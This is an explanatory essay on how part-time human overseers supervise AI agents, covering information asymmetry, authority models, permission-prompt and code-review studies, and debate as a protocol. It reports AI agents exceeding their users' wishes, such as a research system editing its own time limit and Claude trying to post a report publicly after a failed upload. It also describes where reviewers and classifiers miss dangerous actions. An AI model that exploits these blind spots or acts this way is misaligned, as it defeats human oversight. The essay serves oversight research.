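# Part-time overseers of full-time agents: information asymmetry and the oversight designs that survive it

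## The information gap between a part-time overseer and a full-time agent

In oversight, an agent does a piece of work and an overseer has the right to approve, reject or correct it. The agent can be an AI system, a company's management or a regulated firm. Overseers usually have many other things to do. If an AI agent spends eight hours changing a large program and a person then looks over the result for 30 seconds, the agent has spent 960 times as long on the change as the overseer.

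By the end of the eight hours, the agent may have a record of which approaches failed, which tests it skipped and which numbers it guessed. The overseer has only what they can learn from 30 seconds of reading, often from text the agent wrote. Economists and lawyers call this gap an information asymmetry. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study of AI systems that act on people's behalf, lists it as one of four enduring problems of agency relationships, along with authority, loyalty and delegation to subagents.

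Oversight can work even when the overseer spends far less time on a task than the agent did, if the result is easy to check. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. But most work cannot be checked that quickly, and more careful review reduces the number of agents one person can supervise. If each agent produces one item a day, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds per item can cover 960 agents in an eight-hour day. At half an hour per item, the number falls to 16. Management theorists call this limit the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the term to AI and treats as an open question how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

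Hurried judgments also shape AI systems before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators pick the better of two answers to the same request, and developers usually train a second model to predict those picks. The AI system then tries out different answers, and training adjusts it toward those that the second model scores highly. The evaluators are overseers, and training can build their mistakes into the system. If they prefer wrong answers that look right, the system will tend to produce more such answers.

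The standard theory of RLHF leaves out this difficulty. It assumes that evaluators see everything relevant and are more likely to choose the better option when its advantage is larger. If so, their choices are enough to infer what they really want. Lang and colleagues (2024) object that people may fail to understand a situation even when they see all of it, and that they will see only part of what AI agents see as the agents move into more complex settings.

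### Too little time, or too little understanding

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let overseers supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. Overseers may be unable to check the work for two different reasons. They may lack the time to check work they could understand, or the work may be too difficult for them however much time they have.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has argued that scalable oversight is more centrally a response to a shortage of human time than to AI actions too subtle for any person to understand, though discussions tend to focus on the latter. An AI project will have so many actions to oversee that it can spend only a tiny part of its total labor on checking each one, and that limit determines how subtle a problem the overseers can detect. For sufficiently subtle actions the two problems are the same in practice, since a check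 that would take more labor than the entire project is as far out of reach as an impossible one. However, Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early transformative systems that are not far above human ability. It seems quite plausible to him that a harmful action by such a system would get past someone who spends only a few minutes on it, though implausible that it would get past everyone on the project giving it their full attention.

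On this view, the measure of an oversight method is how much quality it delivers per hour of human time. If larger models learn more from each example, developers might do better to collect far fewer judgments than they do today, each much more expensive. It also helps to distinguish between overseers producing too few judgments for a given budget and producing them too late, which leaves agents waiting for approval and training running on outdated feedback.

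Critics asked Shlegeris what it would mean to "understand an action." When a maze-solving program turns left at a corner, it is hard to say what understanding that turn would mean, apart from understanding the whole route. Programming is a better example. An AI system is told to fix a bug, writes code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, such as opening a security hole, and can read the code, the tests and, if necessary, everything the system did along the way. With enough time, the reviewer could tell how good the change is without knowing the best possible change.

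That answers the objection for code, but large tasks are still difficult to review. A reviewer may decide that a big piece of work is sound provided that some component does its job, and never open that component. The approval then depends on something nobody examined, and the reviewer may forget that it does. For some other work, more hours of review may not help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI agents for AI safety research, warns that the agents' solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Shlegeris's case is strongest for actions with definite effects, such as a change to a program, and weaker for research whose merits experts would dispute even with ample time.

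### Weber's dilettante

The gap long predates AI. The German sociologist Max Weber described it in the early twentieth century in "Bureaucracy", reprinted in translation in *The Anthropology of the State*. Full-time work is part of his definition of a modern official. Officials used to handle public business as a secondary activity, but in a developed bureaucracy it demands their full working capacity, after thorough training in a specialty. Weber called the political master who commands them "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this held for every kind of master, including a people with the power of referendum, a parliament, an elected president and an absolute monarch. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees on abolishing serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the occasional ideas of an amateur.

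Weber added that officials work to widen the gap. Diplomats and soldiers have real reasons for secrecy, but he saw officials defend the "office secret" far outside those fields. They resist when a parliament tries to gather expert knowledge itself, for example through a right of investigation, because a poorly informed parliament is powerless. An absolute monarch is in some ways the worst placed of all masters because he depends on the bureaucracy alone for information. A constitutional king can control his officials better because he hears public criticism of them.

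Rulers partly made up for their ignorance with the collegiate body, a standing council in which several experts submitted written positions, the other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler approved or rejected the result. This let the ruler use experts to check one another. But the procedure was cumbersome, and Weber observed that single ministers replaced such councils once administration required quick and unambiguous decisions. Debate between AI systems, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge, similarly uses one system to check the other.

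### Informed oversight

Weber's officials had their own interests to protect. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of the problem, which he called informed oversight, that arises from the reward alone. He starts from the idea that the process behind a decision can contain information about its quality that the finished product lacks. Suppose someone trains an AI system to make original art and rewards it for each painting by looking at the painting. A copy of an obscure work may earn the same reward as an original. The overseer can look up which pictures the system consulted if they were in an external store, but if the memory of the copied picture is in the system's numerical weights, there is no such list, and the overseer would need new techniques to find it.

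Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An overseer with a utility function U, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, supervises a weaker agent. The agent produces an action y, and the overseer gives it a reward B(y). The overseer wants rewards that motivate the agent to do as well as it can according to U. This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent cannot tell where the estimate is wrong. Maximizing the reward is then, as far as the agent can tell, the same as maximizing U. This condition is difficult to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because being smarter does not give the overseer the particular facts the agent learned while working out its answer.

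The gap also remains when the overseer watches everything the agent watches. For example, the overseer of an agent that defends a computer network may see every bit that crosses the network and still be unable to tell an attack from ordinary traffic.

An overseer who refuses every action he or she does not understand, or requires an explanation with every proposal, will rule out some actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that may never take those actions will perform worse than a competitor's agent that may. Overseers also cannot cleanly separate the actions they understand from the rest, since almost any action has some consequences they foresee and others they miss. In practice, people also approve actions because similar ones turned out well before, which is sensible but can be exploited. Suppose that a defensive measure happens to blind the network's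 attack detector. The detector then reports fewer attacks, the measure builds an excellent track record, and the overseer rewards more measures like it.

### Aghion and Tirole's model of authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They follow Weber in tracing the difference to asymmetric information. An overseer can always reverse an agent's decision, but will not do so if the agent is much better informed and their aims do not differ too much.

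In the model, an overseer and an agent can choose among at least three projects or do nothing. The projects all look alike to anyone who has not investigated, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The agent investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability e; otherwise it learns nothing. The overseer investigates separately and succeeds with probability E. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

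An overseer who learns the payoffs picks the project that suits the overseer best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, it recommends its own favorite and the overseer approves, because the agent's favorite has some value for the overseer on average and a blind choice does not. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead. The overseer therefore decides with probability E and the agent with probability (1 − E)e, even though the overseer holds all the formal authority.

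Let B be the profit that the overseer gets from the overseer's favorite project, and b the private benefit that the agent gets from its own favorite. Private benefit includes perks, experience, a chance to show ability, or less work. Shared interests enter through two numbers between 0 and 1. When the agent's favorite goes ahead, the overseer receives αB on average; when the overseer's favorite goes ahead, the agent receives βb on average. Writing C(E) and c(e) for the costs of effort, the two payoffs are:

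Overseer: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

Suppose an overseer has very little time, so that E = 0.05, and the agent is diligent, with e = 0.9. The overseer makes the decision 5% of the time, the agent makes it 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, and in the remaining 9.5% of cases neither knows enough to act. The overseer's loss depends almost entirely on α. When their interests are closely shared (α = 0.9), the overseer collects 0.05B + 0.855 × 0.9B, or about 82% of the profit an overseer would get by always knowing the best project. With α = 0.5 the figure is 48%, and with α = 0.1 it is below 14%.

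The overseer and the agent each choose their effort in view of the other's. The overseer checks up to the point where (1 − αe)B = C′(E). The left side is the gain from a slightly better chance of knowing, which shrinks as the agent becomes more diligent and as their interests converge. The overseer therefore has good reason to check a competent and well-disposed agent less. The agent works up to the point where (1 − E)b = c′(e). Closer oversight (a higher E) weakens the agent's initiative, because the more often the overseer will step in, the less often the agent's own findings decide anything.

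Suppose, for example, that the agent's cost grows with the square of e, at a rate that makes e = 0.9 its best choice when E = 0.05. If the overseer then checks ten times as well, so that E = 0.5, the agent's best choice drops to about 0.47. The table gives the overseer's payoff before the cost of checking, both for this agent and for one that keeps working as hard as before.

| Shared interests | E = 0.05, e = 0.9 | E = 0.5, e falls to 0.47 | E = 0.5, e stays at 0.9 |
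|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 0.820B | 0.713B | 0.905B |
| α = 0.5 | 0.478B | 0.618B | 0.725B |

Checking more hurts the overseer when the two sides' interests are closely shared, even if checking is free, but helps when their interests are half shared. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as a taxpayer hiding income or a manager embezzling. In those cases, more checking always makes the agent behave better.

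In the model, when one overseer has several agents, attention to any of them makes attention to the rest harder, so E falls for each. Aghion and Tirole find that the best size for an organization always leaves its head overloaded, in the sense that one more subordinate, with everybody's behavior held fixed, costs more than he or she brings in. The overload makes it believable that the head will not interfere, which a promise alone could not do. Urgency has a similar effect. In a variant where the overseer starts to investigate only after the proposal arrives, a shorter deadline leads to a more cursory look, and if α is high enough the overseer approves without looking at all. An agent whose project would not pass inspection may then gain by submitting it late, although an overseer who expects this can treat lateness as a warning.

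In the model, an agent that can hand over something to make the overseer's investigation easier gains from doing so only if β is greater than e. This is the most uncomfortable result for an overseer who relies on the agent for information. With e = 0.9, as in the example above, the agent helps only if it expects the overseer's own choice to give it more than 90% of its private benefit. A well-informed agent therefore has little to gain from an informed overseer unless their interests nearly coincide, which is close to what Weber reported of officials and parliaments.

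An overseer who knows nothing can still benefit from the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one of the serious projects would harm the overseer, and the agent holds evidence that the overseer can verify without effort. The overseer can then withhold approval until the agent shows that its proposal is not the harmful one. The agent's assurance alone would not be enough, so this depends on evidence that is easy to check.

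### How well the model fits AI systems

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to managers who use AI for advice. A system that proposes the options and frames their trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the right to sign off. This part of the model carries over fairly easily to part-time overseers of full-time agents, but two other parts do not.

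Private benefit is one of them. An AI system has no career and no perks. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) models the delegation of public tasks to AI as a principal-agent relation. It grants that AI systems lack intention, but notes that their outputs can still diverge from the government's goals because of biased training data, misspecified models or badly defined objectives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise says that most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that this will probably change once agents act for many people and organizations, or for other agents with unknown objectives. So α can be well below 1 even when the agent has no real private benefit b.

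For a system trained by RLHF, the closest equivalent to the agent's private benefit in Aghion and Tirole's model is probably the reward, and this leaves the overseer worse off than in the model. There, the overseer's chance of learning the truth does not depend on what the agent proposes, but training can make it depend on that. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, optimization pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An overseer who notices 5% of the flaws in a random sample of work might then notice a smaller share in work that training has shaped to win approval.

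Initiative is the other point that fits AI systems poorly. An employee whose boss keeps overruling him may stop trying. There is no general reason to expect that of an AI system, for which effort is no burden. The last column of the table therefore applies to such a system, and closer oversight helps at either level of shared interests. However, a related loss can occur in training. If evaluators reject every proposal they cannot follow, the system learns to offer only those they can, and its overseers lose whatever else it might have found.

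When the agent is a machine, the effort problem moves to the people working alongside it. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the Aghion-Tirole model to include an AI that learns the payoffs with probability E at no extra cost and a human employee whose effort is costly. The better the AI, the less the human investigates, and people "fall asleep at the wheel". In one worked version, the AI makes the final decision and the human's cost of effort grows with the square of that effort. If the human and the organization share interests to the degree α = 0.9, an AI with E below about 89% leaves the organization worse off than having no AI, because the human's lost effort outweighs what the AI contributes. The organization always gains from a better AI if the assumed costs make human effort respond only weakly to the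 AI's quality, or if the human's interests are far enough from the organization's.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar result for a single decision. A person who can either accept an AI recommendation or work the problem out alone weighs the gain in accuracy against the effort. Accepting can be rational even for someone who would have been more accurate than the AI, if the difference is too small to be worth the effort.

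Paying reviewers for accurate results gives them less reason to check carefully as AI systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models an AI that makes an error with probability p and a reviewer who catches it with probability q, which rises with effort, so the final result is wrong with probability p(1 − q). If the reviewer earns a fixed bonus for each correct result, extra care changes the result only when the AI has made an error, so the expected reward for that care is proportional to p. The paper proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. With the fixed bonus, when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bonus needed to keep a reviewer equally careful rises a hundredfold.

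## What human reviewers catch when they have seconds

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a measurement of q, the reviewer's chance of catching an error, for one common kind of hurried review. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, a permission prompt shows the user a proposed command, which the user approves or refuses, often in the middle of other work.

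### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

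The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model that only allows or blocks commands) takes the user's place. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
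|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were mostly hard for people too. An organization that relies on a person to catch what a classifier misses should therefore expect less than that person's average catch rate.

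The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

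Developers at work might do better or worse than the testers. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also did not know the project, which makes it harder to tell an intended deletion from a disastrous one. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The classifier's 89% is also open to question, because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused during the experiment, and a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. The best available figure for harmless commands refused comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version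 of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of the harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 real commands from the company's employees. But it also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

These objections could change both numbers considerably, but their effect would have to be enormous to change which is higher. A reviewer three times as good as the testers would still catch only 41% of the commands. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people who see dozens of prompts a day review them that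 carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who do not, and an AI model graded the harm.

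### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic earlier put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more telling. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

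The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times their rejection rate for single commands. The unit of review probably explains some of this difference. Plans are in ordinary language, so users who know what the work is for can compare a plan with that purpose, while the purpose of a single command may be clear only to someone who has followed the previous 40. Users also make one decision about a large piece of work when they review a plan, so a minute of thought covers more of the work.

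However, 39% is a rejection rate, not a catch rate. Users also reject plans because they have changed their minds, prefer another approach or want to add a requirement. The figure doesn't measure how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users approved. To compare plan review with command review fairly, an experimenter would have to plant flaws in both plans and commands.

A reviewer who approves a good plan may also miss what the agent does next. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. The paper cites the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster,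 a step nobody reading a plan for those experiments would have predicted.

In a similar case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked it. The original plan could have been entirely reasonable, since the dangerous step arose only after the upload failed. Reviewing plans therefore cannot replace checking actions, but different reviewers can do each. The evidence favors using scarce human attention to review plans and a classifier to check individual commands.

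### Fading attention and rare targets

Psychologists studied lapses like these long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Later research on sustained watching, or vigilance, found that people also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief. A mammogram or a permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so looking away at the wrong moment can't alone explain a miss.

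People miss rare targets more often, even when the targets stay in view. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it was there. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches for much rarer targets, using data from a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer may therefore catch most of an agent's common mistakes but miss most of its unusual ones.

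Trained experts show the effect too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a trade-press article, describes an experiment in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast cancer screening workload, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the separate session. The images were identical, so the difference came from the reading conditions, and the rarity of cancer in the clinic is the obvious candidate.

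People do not miss rare targets more often in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. No one has shown that results about images carry over fully to commands and code, either. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, and the image studies predict many misses in that situation. But the experiment had no condition in which dangerous commands were common, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from fatigue or from testers' failure to recognize the danger.

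If the rarity of errors does affect how well people review agents' work, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as agents improve. The incentive models predict this for reviewers who weigh the reward for care against the effort. The search experiments suggest that it can also happen to reviewers who are trying to find errors, because they stop searching sooner or stop looking for the right features.

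### Attempts to help people find rare targets

Making reviewers slow down has a poor record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only change that increased detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned after each response whether they were right. This change also increased false alarms.

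Other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts and notes that this did not help either. Giving reviewers more seconds per item, or confirming that they have looked at everything, may therefore do little to raise the catch rate.

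Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of L-shaped figures for a letter T, which was present in 10% of the displays. Each student did the task once without extra trials and once with 50 extra trials that included feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials all contained a T and were scattered through the task. For the others, they came in a single block, and half contained a T. Both versions helped students find more targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took slightly longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

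Later experiments showed why the method is hard to transfer. When people looked for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the planted trials had contained each letter. Eye tracking indicated that planted targets draw people's attention toward similar-looking items rather than making them inspect more of the display. The method helped because targets no longer seemed rare, and feedback did not seem to be essential.

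Airport X-ray systems already project fictitious weapons into images of real luggage, tell screeners immediately when they find one, and record each screener's performance. A company could plant dangerous commands among its developers' permission prompts in the same way. This would at least show how often its reviewers catch such commands, which few organizations know. But the planted commands would have to resemble the agent's real failures, and the most worrying failures may be ones nobody has seen yet.

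### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports and to stop checking for what it doesn't report. In a simulated flight task in the 1990s, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some people a mostly reliable aid that alerted them to events on their instruments. When the aid didn't report an event, these people missed it more often than people who had no aid.

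Passi and Singh similarly argue that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. A user facing a permission prompt is in much the same position as someone with an automated aid. A usually competent system has already chosen the command, so refusing it means overruling that system.

The agent's explanations may make human reviewers catch less. Anthropic hides them from its classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands lowered the classifier's performance on the test set of real unwanted actions. Human users see all of this text, and they need some of it to understand what the agent is doing.

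### When agents write the code that people review

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of a shared program. Reviewers usually have minutes or hours instead of seconds, but AI agents have greatly increased how much they have to read. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) found that the average change submitted by a person at Meta had 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If the two averages cover the same changes, each developer now produces roughly three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

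Economists find signs of the same bottleneck in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two start with equal weight in the standard production formula with that elasticity, and human effort stays fixed. Doubling AI effort raises output by about 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%.

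Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, the software analytics company that supplied the data, a preliminary version of their paper finds that AI speeds up coding without significantly increasing the number of features shipped. Review is one possible reason, but Jellyfish also mentions time spent on requirements, design, testing and deployment, and the possibility that it is too early to see an effect.

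#### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. They asked survey respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding how their experience had changed.

| Experience | More often or agree | Less often or disagree |
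|---|---|---|
| The change under review was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |
| Review is more mentally draining than before | 56% | 24% |

One interviewee said of colleagues, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review". The fourth and fifth rows of the table show that written descriptions now more often give the context a reviewer needs, but the person who submitted the change is less able to answer questions about it. Another interviewee used to review changes more lightly when the author's code typically worked. Now any author may have submitted an agent's work without reading it, so the interviewee feels that every change needs the scrutiny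 an intern's code would get. Reviewers therefore lose one of their quickest ways to decide where to look closely.

AI review tools have not clearly relieved the pressure on reviewers. Most respondents thought the tools had made their own reviews better and faster, but those who used them reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The most likely explanation is that developers with too much to review turn to the tools. These are reports about workload from the 9% of invited developers who responded, and they do not show whether tired or hasty reviewers missed anything.

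#### What reviewers did

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

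The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month both before and after the surge, but silently approved about twice as many afterward. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the additional changes without it.

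When He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labeled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The decline in commented reviews therefore seems to come more from the volume of work than from special trust in AI.

#### What happened to errors

If reviewers were missing many more errors, more changes should have needed reversing later, but the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly at the company in He and colleagues' study. Programmers there were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Many of the lost comments might not have been catching serious errors, or automated reviewers, which by the end covered 84% of changes,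 might have caught those errors instead. However, reversals don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Safer changes may also be more likely to be labeled as AI-written.

Adams and colleagues describe a system at Meta that is built to pick out low-risk changes, approve them without a human reviewer, and send the others to people. Developers reverse the changes it handles at a third of the rate of other changes, and these changes cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But low-risk changes should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them, so these rates don't show whether the system catches more errors than a human reviewer. To learn that, Meta would have to give both the same changes, some with known errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

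## How little of a debate a judge needs to read

Hurried reviewers have to find the problem themselves in work that is mostly sound. In a debate, a second AI system looks for the problem, and the judge looks closely only at the point where the two systems end up disagreeing.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, so one system's win is the other's loss. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

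Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or temperatures. The full case for any destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single branch, so the amount the judge must read grows with the length of a branch. A debater who jumps to another branch, for example by proposing Hawaii, has conceded the point and should lose.

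The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and their own test of it was small. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels, which the debaters could choose but not alter. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debate is useful only if the debaters can show the judge some evidence of this kind.

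### Rival advocates

Economists had already asked when rivalry can make up for an overseer's ignorance. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modeled a decision-maker whose information comes from people who have a stake in the decision and can withhold facts but not forge them.

A sophisticated decision-maker may need only one such informant. A lender that knows borrowers want to look safe can assume the worst about any debt a borrower doesn't mention, so a borrower with moderate debts does better to disclose them. But the lender has to know what the borrower wants and which facts to ask about, and part-time overseers often lack that knowledge.

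Competition can replace that knowledge if the informants' interests are opposed enough. Then, whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, someone stands to lose and has a reason to produce the fact that would change the decision. Rivals who all gain from hiding the same fact will all hide it, so rivalry alone is not enough. Debate creates the opposition through its rewards, but the side with a reason to expose a mistake must also be able to do so, and this turns out to be the hardest condition to meet.

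### One faulty step in a billion

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate in 2020. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes their version, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. The copy doesn't know what was argued after that point, so it can't adjust its answers to match.

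Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyze a stricter version, in which one debater commits to every step of a computation. They represent the computation as a network of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one; an AND gate, for instance, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the gates connect. Alice claims that the final output is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1. The debate then goes as follows:

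1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her record or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If her record ends in 1, he points to the final gate.
3. The judge reads the gate number, Alice's output for that gate, and the gate's two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's output is wrong, or if he has pointed to the final gate and it reads 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

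The honest side can always win. If the true output is 0 and Alice is honest, every gate in her record is right, so Bob has no faulty gate to name. If the true output is 1, Alice concedes if her record ends in 1. If it ends in 0, at least one gate must be wrong, because a record that starts from the real input and gets every gate right ends in the real output. Bob names the faulty gate and wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read for the honest side to be sure of winning. Cross-examination gives an upper bound of log2(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates. Naming one gate takes log2(size) bits, because each bit of a gate number halves the remaining candidates. The gate's output and its two inputs add three more.

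In a computation with 2^30 gates (about a billion), Bob needs 30 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads at most 33 bits. That is about four typed characters, compared with a full record of 134 megabytes. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge reads.

The judge can read so few bits because the debaters write and read a lot. In a shorter debate, Alice and Bob could trace back from the final gate, taking turns choosing which input to follow, until they reached a bit of the original question that the judge could look up. The judge would then read about one bit per layer of gates, or 1,001 bits for a network of a million gates in 1,000 layers, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

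No debate can do much better. A judge who reads ten bits per debate, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most 1,023 different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on more input bits than that, the judge will never read some of them and can't notice when they change. For a question whose answer depends on a million input bits, the judge therefore needs to read about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

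### Which problems a debate can settle

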